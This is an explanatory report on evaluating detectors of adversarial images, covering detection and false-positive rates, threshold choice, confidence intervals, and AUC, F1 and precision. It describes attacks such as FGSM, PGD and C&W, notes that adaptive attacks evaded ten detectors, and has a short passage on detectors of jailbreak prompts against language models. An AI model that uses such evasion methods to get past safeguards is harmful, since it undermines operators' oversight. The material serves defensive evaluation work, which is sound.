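# Detection rate and false-positive rate of adversarial-example detectors: how to report and compare them

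## What a detector of adversarial examples does and which errors it makes

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually only slightly, so that an image classifier mislabels it. A detector runs alongside the classifier, scores every incoming image, and flags the image as adversarial when the score passes a threshold. Researchers judge a detector by its detection rate, the share of attacked images it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of unaltered images it flags.

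The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the photograph's pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference, but the classifier GoogLeNet changed its answer. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the picture and gives the labels as "panda" before the change and "gibbon" after.

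Suppose a detector runs alongside that classifier and receives both versions of the photograph. If it flags the altered panda, this is a true positive, and the system can refuse the image or ask a person to look at it. If it doesn't flag the altered panda, this is a miss, and the system uses the label "gibbon". If the original photograph passes without a flag, this is a true negative. If the detector flags the original, this is a false positive, and the system needlessly discards a correct answer.

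### From scores to counts

For example, the detector in *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) computes its score by running the classifier on the input image and on a simplified copy, such as one with fewer shades of grey or some smoothing. Each run gives a probability for every class, and the score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the two sets are identical and 2 when each run puts all its probability on a different class. Simplifying a clean image rarely changes the probabilities much, so most clean images score near 0. Simplifying an attacked image often removes the alteration, so the classifier gives the copy the right label and the score rises towards 2. If the detector uses several kinds of simplification, it takes the largest score.

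For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Xu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0029, using only clean images and allowing no more than 5% of them to exceed it. Their test set held 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images. They used half of the set to choose the threshold and the other half to measure the rates. The table below illustrates these rates by applying them to all 2,000 images and rounding to whole images, so the counts are not ones they reported.

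| Images | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| Attacked, all attempts | 868 | 132 | 1,000 |
| – attack succeeded | 839 | 16 | 855 |
| – attack failed | 29 | 116 | 145 |

The false-positive rate is 40 out of 1,000 (4.0%). The detection rate is 839 out of 855 (98.1%) if failed attacks are excluded, or 868 out of 1,000 (86.8%) if they are included. The miss rate is one minus the detection rate, or 1.9% and 13.2% respectively. A detection rate and the false-positive rate at the same threshold form an operating point, and a different threshold would produce a different pair.

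The same counts give two more rates. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that make the classifier err before any detector is applied, here 85.5%. The undetected success rate is the share of attempts that fool the classifier without being flagged, here 16 out of 1,000, or 1.6%. This second rate is probably the most useful to someone running the system, since it measures how often attacks get through.

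### Attacks that fail

The gap between 98.1% and 86.8% comes entirely from the 145 attack attempts that failed. The quickest attack in the test made the classifier mislabel only 46 of its 100 digits. The other 54 images were also altered, but the classifier still labeled them correctly.

Xu and colleagues think it is useful to flag failed attacks, because an operator who notices them can catch an attacker who is still searching for one that works. Flagging a clean image has no such use, so they count failed attacks and clean images separately. Unless they state otherwise, their "detection rate" covers only successful attacks. Excluding failed attacks affects the rate most when attacks often fail. With a stricter threshold, which flagged 0.40% of clean MNIST images, their detector caught 78.75% of successful attacks but 69.08% of all attempts. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, where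 about 97% of attempts succeeded, it caught 61.88% of successful attacks and 60.87% of all attempts, at a false-positive rate of 1.28%.

The number of successful attacks also depends on how success is defined. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong label, and in a targeted attack, one particular wrong label. Xu and colleagues count a targeted attack as a success only if the classifier gives that particular label. In one of their targeted attacks on MNIST, the classifier gave the target label for 48 of 100 digits, the correct label for 40, and a different wrong label for the other 12. Those 12 would also be successes if any error counted.

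If the classifier already mislabels an image, an untargeted attack on it can be counted as a success even if the attacker changes nothing. The ImageNet classifier in the same experiments ranked the right label first only 68% of the time, so nearly a third of the images could be counted as successful attacks without being altered. Xu and colleagues avoided this by attacking only images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

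### The three datasets

Most published figures come from three image collections. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale digits of 28×28 pixels, 10,000 of them for testing. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes. ImageNet, in the version that most classifiers use, has 1.2 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes. The photographs vary in size, and researchers usually resize them to about 224×224 pixels.

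MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are very different problems for an attacker. An MNIST image consists of 784 numbers, a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 (three colour values per pixel), and an ImageNet photograph at the usual size of about 150,000.

### How far the attacker may move the image

Without some limit on the alteration, the whole exercise would be pointless, since an attacker could simply replace the panda with a picture of a gibbon. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, build the limit into their definition through a human annotator: the classifier's answer changes and the person's does not. Nobody can ask a person about every test image, so experiments use a measured distance in place of human judgement. In the form that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse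 Parameter-free Attacks*, use, one starts with an image x that the classifier labels correctly as c. An altered image x′ is then adversarial if

C(x′) ≠ c and d(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where C(x′) is the classifier's label for x′, d is a distance, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make.

Most papers measure the change to an image with one of three distances. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L2 is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can change every value by up to ε. For an MNIST digit with pixel values from 0 to 1, changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 in all three norms. Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L0 distance of 784, an L2 distance of 2.8 and an L∞ distance of 0.1.

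One attack can make smaller changes than another when measured in one norm and larger changes when measured in a different one. In Xu and colleagues' test on MNIST, a fast L∞ attack changed no pixel by more than about 0.30 and had an average L2 distance of 5.9. A slower attack that minimises L2 had an average distance of only 2.9 but changed some pixels by 0.66. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) say that none of these norms perfectly measures what people perceive as similar, and they don't choose a best one.

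Papers also need to state the pixel scale when they report ε. Some let pixel values run from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255, so an ε of 8 in one paper is the same budget as 0.031 in another. In the panda example, ε was 0.007, which is one step of an 8-bit image on GoogLeNet's own pixel scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same step is about 0.004. A larger budget makes a wrong label more likely, but as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes, it also makes the change easier for a person to see.

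### The attacks behind the figures

A handful of attacks recur in detector papers:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method (2014), takes a single step: it moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the classifier's error.
- BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats that step in smaller portions and keeps the result within ε; PGD, projected gradient descent, is essentially the same procedure, often from a random starting point.
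- DeepFool looks for the smallest change that carries the image over the nearest boundary between two classes.
- Carlini–Wagner, or C&W, searches for an image that is both close to the original and wrongly labelled, with separate versions for L0, L2 and L∞.
- AutoAttack (2020) runs four attacks in sequence, two of them versions of PGD that set their own step size.

Attacks differ enormously in running time and in strength. In the 2017 tests, FGSM took 0.002 seconds per MNIST image, while the L∞ version of C&W took about 50 seconds. Because some attacks are weak, a failed attack is only weak evidence that a defence is good. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack against more than 50 classifiers from published papers, and in all but one case accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. They propose AutoAttack as the minimum test for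 any new defence. However, it is designed to test classifiers, and by default its four attacks do not account for a separate detector.

A static attack targets only the classifier and ignores the detector. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the detector to try to get past both. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, call the static attacker a "zero-knowledge adversary" and consider this the weakest test, which any defence should pass easily. Their adaptive attacks evaded all ten detectors they examined. They also describe an intermediate case, in which the attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained but has no access to the trained detector itself. The counts in the table above all come from static attacks.

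### Where the score comes from

Detectors fall into three main families.

A trained detector learns from examples to distinguish adversarial inputs from clean ones. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attach a small network to the classifier and train it on clean images and their attacked copies. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely an input is to be adversarial.

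Detectors in the second family use statistics of the classifier's internal features. They compare the feature values for a new image with those that clean images normally produce.

The third family compares the classifier's predictions before and after some filtering of the image, as Feature Squeezing does.

The families have different weaknesses. A trained detector needs many attacked images and may learn features specific to the attacks that produced them. Feature Squeezing needs no attacked images to set its threshold, but it must run the classifier several times for every input. For some statistical scores, a low value indicates an attack. Kernel density estimation, for example, measures how closely an image resembles clean images of the same class and flags the image when the value is too low. Reversing the sign makes a high value indicate an attack, as with most scores, and leaves both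 error rates unchanged. A recent addition to the second family, *NeuroTrace* (2026), looks for traces of an attack in how a network executes internally on a given input.

### A detection rate on its own

A detector that does nothing useful can have a perfect detection rate. If its threshold is below every possible score, it flags all 1,000 attacked images in the table, for a detection rate of 100%, but it also flags all 1,000 clean ones. A detector that ignores the image and flags 55% of inputs at random will have a detection rate and a false-positive rate of about 55% each. Only a difference between the two rates shows that the score contains any information about the attack.

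Carlini and Wagner reported a less extreme case in 2017. Two trained detectors caught about 98% of static C&W attacks on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the detection rate was 70% at a false-positive rate of 40%. On the scale of the table, that means 700 attacked images and 400 clean ones were flagged. Carlini and Wagner considered the CIFAR-10 result a failure even before trying an adaptive attack.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports a detection rate of 97.2% against PGD for its own detector and 69.9% for Feature Squeezing. These figures alone are not enough to rank the detectors, because lowering Feature Squeezing's threshold would raise its detection rate but also flag more clean images. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports detection rates of at least 98.8% on ImageNet, with a false-positive rate under 55%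 even at ε = 1.0. If the false-positive rate is close to 55%, the detector flags about half of all clean photographs.

One remedy is to fix one rate and report the other. *NeuroTrace* reports the detection rate, also called the true-positive rate (TPR), at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%, written "TPR at 1% FPR". It also reports the false-positive rate at a detection rate of 95%. A detector can't score 100% on the first measure by flagging every input, because its threshold must be high enough to let 99% of clean images pass.

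## Choosing the threshold and measuring the false-positive rate

To report TPR at 1% FPR, a researcher must first find the threshold that gives a 1% FPR. Clean images are limited, so researchers usually set the threshold on some of them and measure the false-positive rate on others. The measured rate rarely matches the target exactly, and the size of the gap depends on the rule for choosing the threshold, the number of images and where they came from.

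### Ways to set a threshold

The simplest rule sets the threshold at a quantile of the scores on clean images, so that only the allowed share of those scores lies above it. With 500 clean images and a 5% target, the 25 highest scores lie above the threshold. This rule needs no attacked images. Xu and colleagues used it for Feature Squeezing, and so did Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*. Qin and colleagues' detector reconstructs the input from the classifier's internal description of the class it has chosen, and the score is the distance between the reconstruction and the original. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of this distance on clean validation images and therefore report a 5% false-positive rate on the validation data. Because the rule guarantees that rate on the images used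 to set the threshold, measuring the false-positive rate requires other clean images.

Researchers choose very different target false-positive rates. Meng and Chen's *MagNet* (2017) describes a detector that passes each image through an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and restore clean images, and flags those that come back badly changed. On MNIST, Meng and Chen used two such detectors and let each flag at most 0.1% of clean validation images. In *Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection* (2021), Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges allowed 10% for their detector SFAD, which attaches extra classifiers to the last layers of the main one.

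If a detector flags an image whenever any one of its checks does, its false-positive rate can be higher than that of any single check. For example, two checks that each flag 0.1% of clean images will together flag between 0.1% and 0.2%. SFAD combines its checks this way. Its thresholds were meant to reject at most 10% of clean images, but it flagged 10.79% on MNIST and 10.90% on CIFAR-10. The combined false positives are a likely reason for the excess. Feature Squeezing avoids this problem by setting a single threshold for the largest of its scores, so the target rate applies to the whole detector.

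Another rule picks the threshold that sorts the most images correctly in a set with equal numbers of clean and attacked images. On such a balanced set,

accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2.

Lowering the threshold is therefore worthwhile whenever the detection rate rises by more percentage points than the false-positive rate, with no limit on the false-positive rate. This rule requires attacked images, and the threshold it produces depends on which attacks were used to make them. It also treats attacks as if they made up half of all inputs. Qin and colleagues point out that the best threshold depends on how likely an attack is.

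A researcher can also tune the detector separately for each attack. This requires examples of every attack, and an operator using the detector would have to know which attack is coming. If each detection rate in a table has its own threshold, the table has no single false-positive rate. An operator who applied all those thresholds to the same score would in effect be using the lowest, which has the highest false-positive rate. In a related calculation, Xu and colleagues pick the best single squeezer (their word for a way of simplifying the image) for each attack, and they call the result "unrealistically optimistic". The thresholds in that calculation still come from clean images.

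For their main results, Xu and colleagues also used attacked images, but only to choose the configuration. They tried several combinations of squeezers and kept the one with the best detection rates across all the attacks.

### Feature Squeezing's target and its results

Xu and colleagues followed the same procedure for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as for MNIST, with a 5% target on one half of the images and the rates measured on the other. They had 1,000 clean images for MNIST, 1,100 for CIFAR-10 and 900 for ImageNet, and as many attacked ones. These are the held-out results:

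| Dataset | Clean images in held-out half (about) | False-positive rate | Detection rate, successful attacks | Detection rate, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 500 | 3.98% | 98.15% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 550 | 4.93% | 84.53% | 22.22% |
| ImageNet | 450 | 8.33% | 85.94% | 25.00% |

The paper's introduction gives the false-positive rates as "around 5%". That is fair for MNIST and CIFAR-10 but too low for ImageNet, where the rate is 8.33%, or 83 false alarms per 1,000 clean photographs instead of 50. Assuming 5% throughout would make the detector look slightly better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even though its ImageNet detection rate came with many more false alarms. Raising the threshold to bring them down to 5% could only have lowered that detection rate or left it unchanged.

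The detector flags failed attacks three to five times as often as clean images, which is a good reason to exclude failed attacks from the false-positive rate. The exact figures in that column are unreliable for the colour datasets, because only 27 attacks failed on each, leaving about a dozen in the held-out half.

In an earlier note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), Xu, Evans and Qi chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy. For each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they attacked the first 1,000 test images in six ways each and added 6,000 clean images, then used half of the total to choose the threshold and the other half to test the detector. On MNIST, the detector caught 99.33% of attacked images at a false-positive rate of 1.73%. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95.27% at a false-positive rate of 20.27%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 87.50%,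 the average of 95.27% and the 79.73% of clean images that passed.

The accuracy rule explains only part of the difference between the false-positive rates of 20.27% and the later 4.93%. The classifier in the note labelled only 78.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 94.84% for the later one. The note also used one squeezer instead of three and tested only versions of the C&W attack. A quantile rule with a 5% target would have kept the false-positive rate well below 20%, but it would also have lowered the detection rate. In the later paper, Xu and colleagues dropped the accuracy rule because most real inputs are benign, and a detector with high accuracy and many false alarms would be useless for many security tasks.

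### Comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate

Xu and colleagues also compared Feature Squeezing with MagNet. They configured MagNet's detectors as the MagNet paper describes, ran them on their own classifiers and images, and measured false-positive rates of 0.40% on MNIST and 1.28% on CIFAR-10. They then adjusted Feature Squeezing's thresholds to match those rates. The table compares the matched results with Feature Squeezing's usual ones. It covers only successful attacks and gives the false-positive rates in brackets.

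| Dataset | Feature Squeezing, usual threshold | Feature Squeezing, matched | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.15% (3.98%) | 78.75% (0.40%) | 95.61% (0.40%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.53% (4.93%) | 61.88% (1.28%) | 50.46% (1.28%) |

At the same false-positive rate, Feature Squeezing trails MagNet by 17 points on MNIST. Without that adjustment, it would have seemed to lead by 2.5. On CIFAR-10 it leads in both cases, but the adjustment reduces its lead from 34 points to 11.

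If Xu and colleagues measured the matched false-positive rates on the held-out half, which has about 500 clean digits, then 0.40% is only two false alarms, and a third would have raised the rate to 0.60%. The comparison is fair in that both detectors were tested on the same images. But the 95% confidence interval for two false alarms in 500 images is about 0.05% to 1.4%, so the result doesn't establish how MagNet performs at a false-positive rate of exactly 0.40%.

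Many papers compare detectors at different false-positive rates. Aldahdooh and colleagues did this when they compared SFAD with five other detectors, two of which appeared earlier in this report. The other three are LID (local intrinsic dimensionality), which uses the distances between an image's features and those of its neighbours; NIC (neural-network invariant checking), which checks for unusual activation patterns within and between layers; and DNR (deep neural rejection), which trains extra classifiers on the last three layers. The figures below are for two of the attacks, and Aldahdooh and colleagues don't state beside them whether failed attacks count.

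| Detector | MNIST: FPR | MNIST: PGD | MNIST: C&W | CIFAR-10: FPR | CIFAR-10: PGD | CIFAR-10: C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | 0.20% | 100.00% | 40.56% | 0.77% | 0.62% | 13.23% |
| LID | 0.81% | 77.03% | 64.43% | 7.30% | 96.81% | 64.52% |
| Feature Squeezing | 5.27% | 97.19% | 98.41% | 5.07% | 4.20% | 56.18% |
| DNR | 10.01% | 59.21% | 57.98% | 10.01% | 18.23% | 44.15% |
| NIC | 10.12% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 10.08% | 100.00% | 61.68% |
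| SFAD | 10.79% | 81.83% | 98.24% | 10.90% | 41.20% | 87.68% |

Two detectors with different false-positive rates can sometimes still be ranked. Lowering a detector's threshold can only add flags, so a detector with a higher detection rate and a lower false-positive rate than another would still detect more if both had the same false-positive rate. On MNIST, MagNet caught every PGD image at a false-positive rate of 0.20%, while SFAD caught 81.83% at 10.79%, so MagNet is clearly better against PGD. Against C&W, MagNet caught 40.56% and SFAD caught 98.24%, but the two can't be ranked from these results because SFAD's false-positive rate was more than fifty times as high.

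On CIFAR-10, SFAD caught 87.68% of C&W images and Feature Squeezing caught 56.18%, but SFAD's false-positive rate was about twice as high. Aldahdooh and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and argue that SFAD's false-positive rate could be reduced with little loss of detection. Their evidence is from MNIST, where cutting the rate to 2% substantially reduced detection of PGD at the two largest budgets and reduced detection of the other attacks by at most 4 points. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, also suggests that tuning SFAD's parameters could improve both of its rates. Rerunning the CIFAR-10 comparison with every detector set to a 5% false-positive rate would be more informative than either argument.

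On CIFAR-10, MagNet had a detection rate of 0.62% for PGD and a false-positive rate of 0.77%. For Feature Squeezing, the rates were 4.20% and 5.07%. Both detectors flagged attacked images slightly less often than clean ones, so at those thresholds they did no better than random flagging.

### How far chance can move a measured rate

For a rate p measured on n independent images, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

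p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The intervals for Feature Squeezing's false-positive rates are 2.3% to 5.7% on MNIST, 3.1% to 6.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.8% to 10.9% on ImageNet. The ImageNet interval is entirely above 5%, so the threshold there was very probably too low.

It doesn't follow that anything was wrong with the method. Xu and colleagues estimated the threshold itself from only about 450 clean photographs, and another 450 would have given a slightly different one. If n₁ images set the threshold and n₂ images measure the rate, the standard deviation of the measured rate around the target is about

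√(p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

With a 5% target and 450 images in each half, the held-out rate has a standard deviation of 1.45 percentage points. It would be 1.03 if the threshold were known exactly. About 95% of such experiments should give a held-out rate between 2.2% and 7.8%, and 8.33% is just outside that range. The exact probability of a rate at least that high is between 2% and 3%. Ignoring the error in the threshold would give about 0.2% and make the result look much less likely than it is. With three datasets, the probability that at least one would have a rate this high is around 7%. Bad luck is therefore a possible but not especially likely explanation.

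The choice of squeezers may have contributed to the excess false alarms. If a combination's threshold happens to be set too low on the first half, the combination will detect more attacks on the second half but also flag more clean images. Choosing the combination with the best detection rate therefore tends to favor thresholds that are too low. Anyone who installed the detector would get the excess false alarms whatever their cause.

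The interval formula fails when a detector flags no clean images, because it then gives an interval of zero width. The "rule of three" covers this case. If the true false-positive rate is p, the probability that n clean images all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If a detector flags none of 500 clean images, its true false-positive rate could therefore still be as high as 0.6%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean images with no flags. The rule also applies to perfect detection rates. Xu and colleagues report 100% detection for several individual attacks, but with about 50 held-out images per attack, the true miss rate could be as high as 6%.

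Turning the interval formula round gives the number of images needed to measure a rate to within a margin h:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h².

| False-positive rate | Margin (percentage points) | Clean images needed (about) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±1 | 1,800 |
| 1% | ±0.2 | 9,500 |
| 0.1% | ±0.02 | 96,000 |

Measuring a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes nearly all 10,000 test images in MNIST or CIFAR-10. Setting the threshold with the same precision takes about as many more, and almost none are left. Training images are a poor substitute because the classifier was trained on them, so their scores may be lower than those of new images. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images are enough to do both at 1%, but not to measure a rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 points.

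### Several attacks on the same image

Detection rates also have sampling error, and it is often larger than you would expect from the number of attacked images. Xu and colleagues started every attack from the same 100 clean images, or seeds, in each dataset, so their 1,000 attacked MNIST images are ten versions of each of 100 digits.

These versions are not independent. If a digit is so clearly written that a little smoothing restores the right label, smoothing will probably restore it after most of the attacks. An ambiguous digit may get past the detector in version after version. If all ten versions of a digit always had the same outcome, the experiment would contain 100 independent results and not 1,000. The usual approximation for cases in between is

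effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of versions per seed and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. Take a detection rate of 85% on 1,000 attacked images. The 95% margin is ±2.2 points if the images are independent and ±7.0 if there are really only 100 results. With a correlation of 0.3, a value chosen purely for illustration, the effective sample size is about 270 and the margin is ±4.3.

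Calculating the correlation requires the outcomes for each seed, which published totals don't include. A researcher who has these outcomes can use a bootstrap instead of the formula. Each round draws 100 seeds at random with replacement, includes every version of each seed drawn, and computes the detection rate. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the rates gives the confidence interval. Drawing individual attacked images instead of seeds would repeat the mistake of treating versions of the same seed as independent.

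The split into halves should also keep all versions of a seed together. Xu and colleagues split their images at random, so one version of a digit image could land in the half used to set the threshold and another in the half used to measure the rates. This did no harm to their threshold because it depended only on clean scores. But a trained detector could learn to recognise a particular digit image in one half and then be tested on another version of it in the other half.

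Clean images can be related in the same way. A thousand consecutive frames from one camera contain far less information about the false-positive rate than a thousand unrelated photographs.

### Which clean images to count

A false-positive rate can cover all clean images or only those that the classifier labels correctly. The choice matters because detectors tend to give high scores to clean images that the classifier mislabels. Qin and colleagues tested a detector on clean MNIST digits with a capsule network, a classifier that represents each class by its own group of units. The network mislabelled 0.6% of the digits, and 0.2% of all digits were both mislabelled and unflagged. The detector therefore flagged about two thirds of the mislabelled digits, with a threshold designed to flag 5% of clean digits overall.

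The classifier mislabels so few MNIST digits that the choice of denominator hardly affects the result. The choice could matter a great deal in the earlier Feature Squeezing note, where the classifier mislabelled about 22% of clean CIFAR-10 images. The note used the first 6,000 test images as its clean set, whether or not the classifier labelled them correctly, and attributes the detector's poor performance to the classifier's unstable predictions. If that detector also flagged two thirds of the mislabelled images, its false-positive rate would still be 20.27% over all clean images, but about 7% over the correctly labelled ones.

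The false-positive rate can be measured on all clean images or only on those the classifier labels correctly. Researchers usually attack only correctly labelled images, so correctly labelled clean images are the better control. They show whether the score responds to the attack and not just to difficult images. Flagging a mislabelled clean image also does little harm, since the label was useless. But an operator can't tell which labels are right, and somebody has to deal with every flag, which is a reason to count all clean images.

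Papers should therefore report the false-positive rate on all clean images as the main figure, along with the rate on those the classifier labels correctly and the classifier's accuracy. In the later Feature Squeezing paper, Xu and colleagues say they took clean images from the test or validation set and don't mention filtering them. If they didn't, the ImageNet classifier probably mislabelled about 140 of the 450 clean photographs used to measure the 8.33% false-positive rate.

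### When the clean images change

The calculations above assume that the clean images in use resemble those used to set the threshold. Qin and colleagues' tests on corrupted MNIST digits suggest what happens when they don't. The digits were damaged by noise, blur, artificial fog and other corruptions, but not by an attacker. The capsule network mislabelled 83.7% of the foggy digits, and 0.0% were both mislabelled and unflagged, so the detector must have flagged at least about 84% of them. By the same reasoning, it flagged at least 12% of the digits with random noise, more than twice the rate the threshold was set for.

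Qin and colleagues count this as a success because the detector can also catch inputs unlike its training data. An operator may well want that, but one who reads each flag as a sign of an attack would mistake many foggy images for attacks.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured the same problem in detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a language model to produce something it would normally refuse. They set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts from real chatbot users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these, depending on the language model. Because they set the threshold on only 200 prompts, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%. Setting it on equally small samples of real prompts gave lower false-positive rates,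 so the high rates were due to the kind of prompt used to set the threshold, not the number of prompts.

When MTK's thresholds were set on real users' prompts, its false-positive rate was between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it caught fewer attacks. On Llama-2, its average detection rate across twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The threshold that gave 96.5% had flagged 23.6% of real users' harmless prompts. Small errors in the threshold could also change the detection rate a lot. For one kind of jailbreak on Llama-2, the detection rate rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

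## What AUC, accuracy, F1 and precision leave out

Results at a single threshold describe a detector poorly if its detection rate changes sharply with the threshold. Many papers therefore report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. Others report accuracy, precision or F1 at one threshold and omit the false-positive rate. All of these scores can be high even when the detector flags far too many clean images, but readers can often calculate the missing false-positive rate.

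### The ROC curve and its area

An ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the detection rate (vertical axis) against the false-positive rate (horizontal axis) for every possible threshold. The curve starts at (0, 0), where the threshold is above the highest score and the detector flags nothing. As the threshold drops past the test images one at a time, each attacked image moves the curve up a step and each clean image moves it a step to the right, until it reaches (1, 1), where the detector flags everything. Random flagging gives a roughly straight diagonal, and a perfect detector's curve goes straight up to (0, 1) before moving right.

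The AUC is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0.5 for random flagging. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half. This probability equals the area under the ROC curve because the curve's steps divide the unit square into small rectangles, one for each pair of an attacked and a clean image. A rectangle lies under the curve exactly when the attacked image has the higher score.

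The AUC doesn't depend on a choice of detection threshold or on the proportion of attacks in the test set. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), which concerns attacks on a robot's control system, uses it for this reason. It defines the "detection floor" as the weakest attack at which the AUC reaches 0.9, and can compare this floor across signals without choosing a detection threshold. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.982 for PGD and 0.880 for FGSM on CIFAR-10, so its score separates clean images from PGD images better than from FGSM images.

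AUC does not give the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate. If 1% of clean images score higher than every attacked image and the other 99% score lower, the AUC is 0.99. But a threshold that flags only that top 1% of clean images catches no attacks. The RAVEN II study warns of this problem and says that AUC "is not a deployment figure".

### Two detectors with an AUC of 0.90

Suppose a detector gives 80% of attacked images a higher score than any clean image and can't distinguish the other 20% from clean ones. Its ROC curve runs straight from (0, 0.8) to (1, 1), so the area under it is (0.8 + 1) / 2 = 0.90.

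Detector B gives every attacked image a higher score than 80% of clean images, but can't tell attacked images from the remaining 20%. Its curve runs straight from (0, 0) to (0.2, 1) and is flat after that. The area is 0.2 / 2 + 0.8 = 0.90, the same as for A.

At a 1% false-positive rate, detector A detects 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 80.2% of attacks, while detector B detects 0.01 / 0.2 = 5%. B detects more attacks than A only when the false-positive rate exceeds about 17%.

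Partial AUC is the area under only part of the ROC curve, such as the part with a false-positive rate of at most 1%. Dividing that area by the width of the range gives the average detection rate over it. Papers need to state the range and whether they divided by its width, because the two values can be very different. For A, the undivided area is only 0.008, while the average detection rate is about 80%.

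F1 combines the detection rate, which papers often call recall in this context, with precision, the share of flagged images that are attacks:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. The table gives each detector's best accuracy and best F1 over all thresholds on a balanced test set.

| Measure | Question it answers | A | B |
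|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | How often does an attacked image outscore a clean one? | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | How many attacks does the detector catch if it may flag 1% of clean images? | 80.2% | 5.0% |
| Partial AUC up to 1% FPR, divided by width | What is the average detection rate over that range? | 80.1% | 2.5% |
| FPR at 95% TPR | How many clean images does the detector flag if it must catch 95% of attacks? | 75% | 19% |
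| Best accuracy | What share of this test set can it sort correctly? | 90% | 90% |
| Best F1 | How high can recall and precision be together on this test set? | 88.9% | 90.9% |

Detector A is much better for someone who can tolerate few false alarms, and detector B for someone who must catch nearly every attack. But the two have the same AUC and accuracy, and B's F1 is only slightly higher.

### What a 60% accuracy can mean

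Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with 60% accuracy can be very useful or entirely useless, depending on its false-positive rate. On a balanced set, 60% accuracy means that the detection rate is 20 percentage points above the false-positive rate. A detector that catches 20% of attacks with no false alarms fits that description, and it may be worth having because every flag is correct. So does a detector that catches every attack but also flags 80% of clean images, which few operators would want.

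Accuracy can rank the worse detector higher. The two trained detectors that Carlini and Wagner considered a failure on CIFAR-10 caught 70% of attacks at a 40% false-positive rate. On a balanced set, that gives 65% accuracy, while a detector that catches 20% of attacks with no false positives gets 60%.

F1 has a similar weakness. A detector that cannot tell adversarial images from clean ones can still get an F1 of 66.7% on a balanced set by flagging every image, which gives a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%.

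### Recovering the false-positive rate

Suppose a test set has N clean and N attacked images. The detector correctly flags N × TPR attacked images and wrongly flags N × FPR clean ones, so

precision = TPR / (TPR + FPR).

Solving for the false-positive rate gives

FPR = TPR × (1 − precision) / precision.

Substituting the formula for precision into the one for F1 gives F1 = 2 × TPR / (TPR + 1 + FPR), and therefore

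FPR = 2 × TPR / F1 − TPR − 1.

If the test set is unbalanced, either result needs to be multiplied by the ratio of attacked to clean images. Precision and F1 change with the proportion of attacks even when the detector's two rates stay the same, so an error in the class ratio makes the result wrong too.

Rounding also introduces error into a false-positive rate calculated from F1 and recall. When both are around 95%, an error of half a percentage point in F1 changes the calculated rate by about one point. Results given to two decimal places, such as 0.95, are therefore precise enough to distinguish a false-positive rate of 2% from one of 20%, but not 0.5% from 1%.

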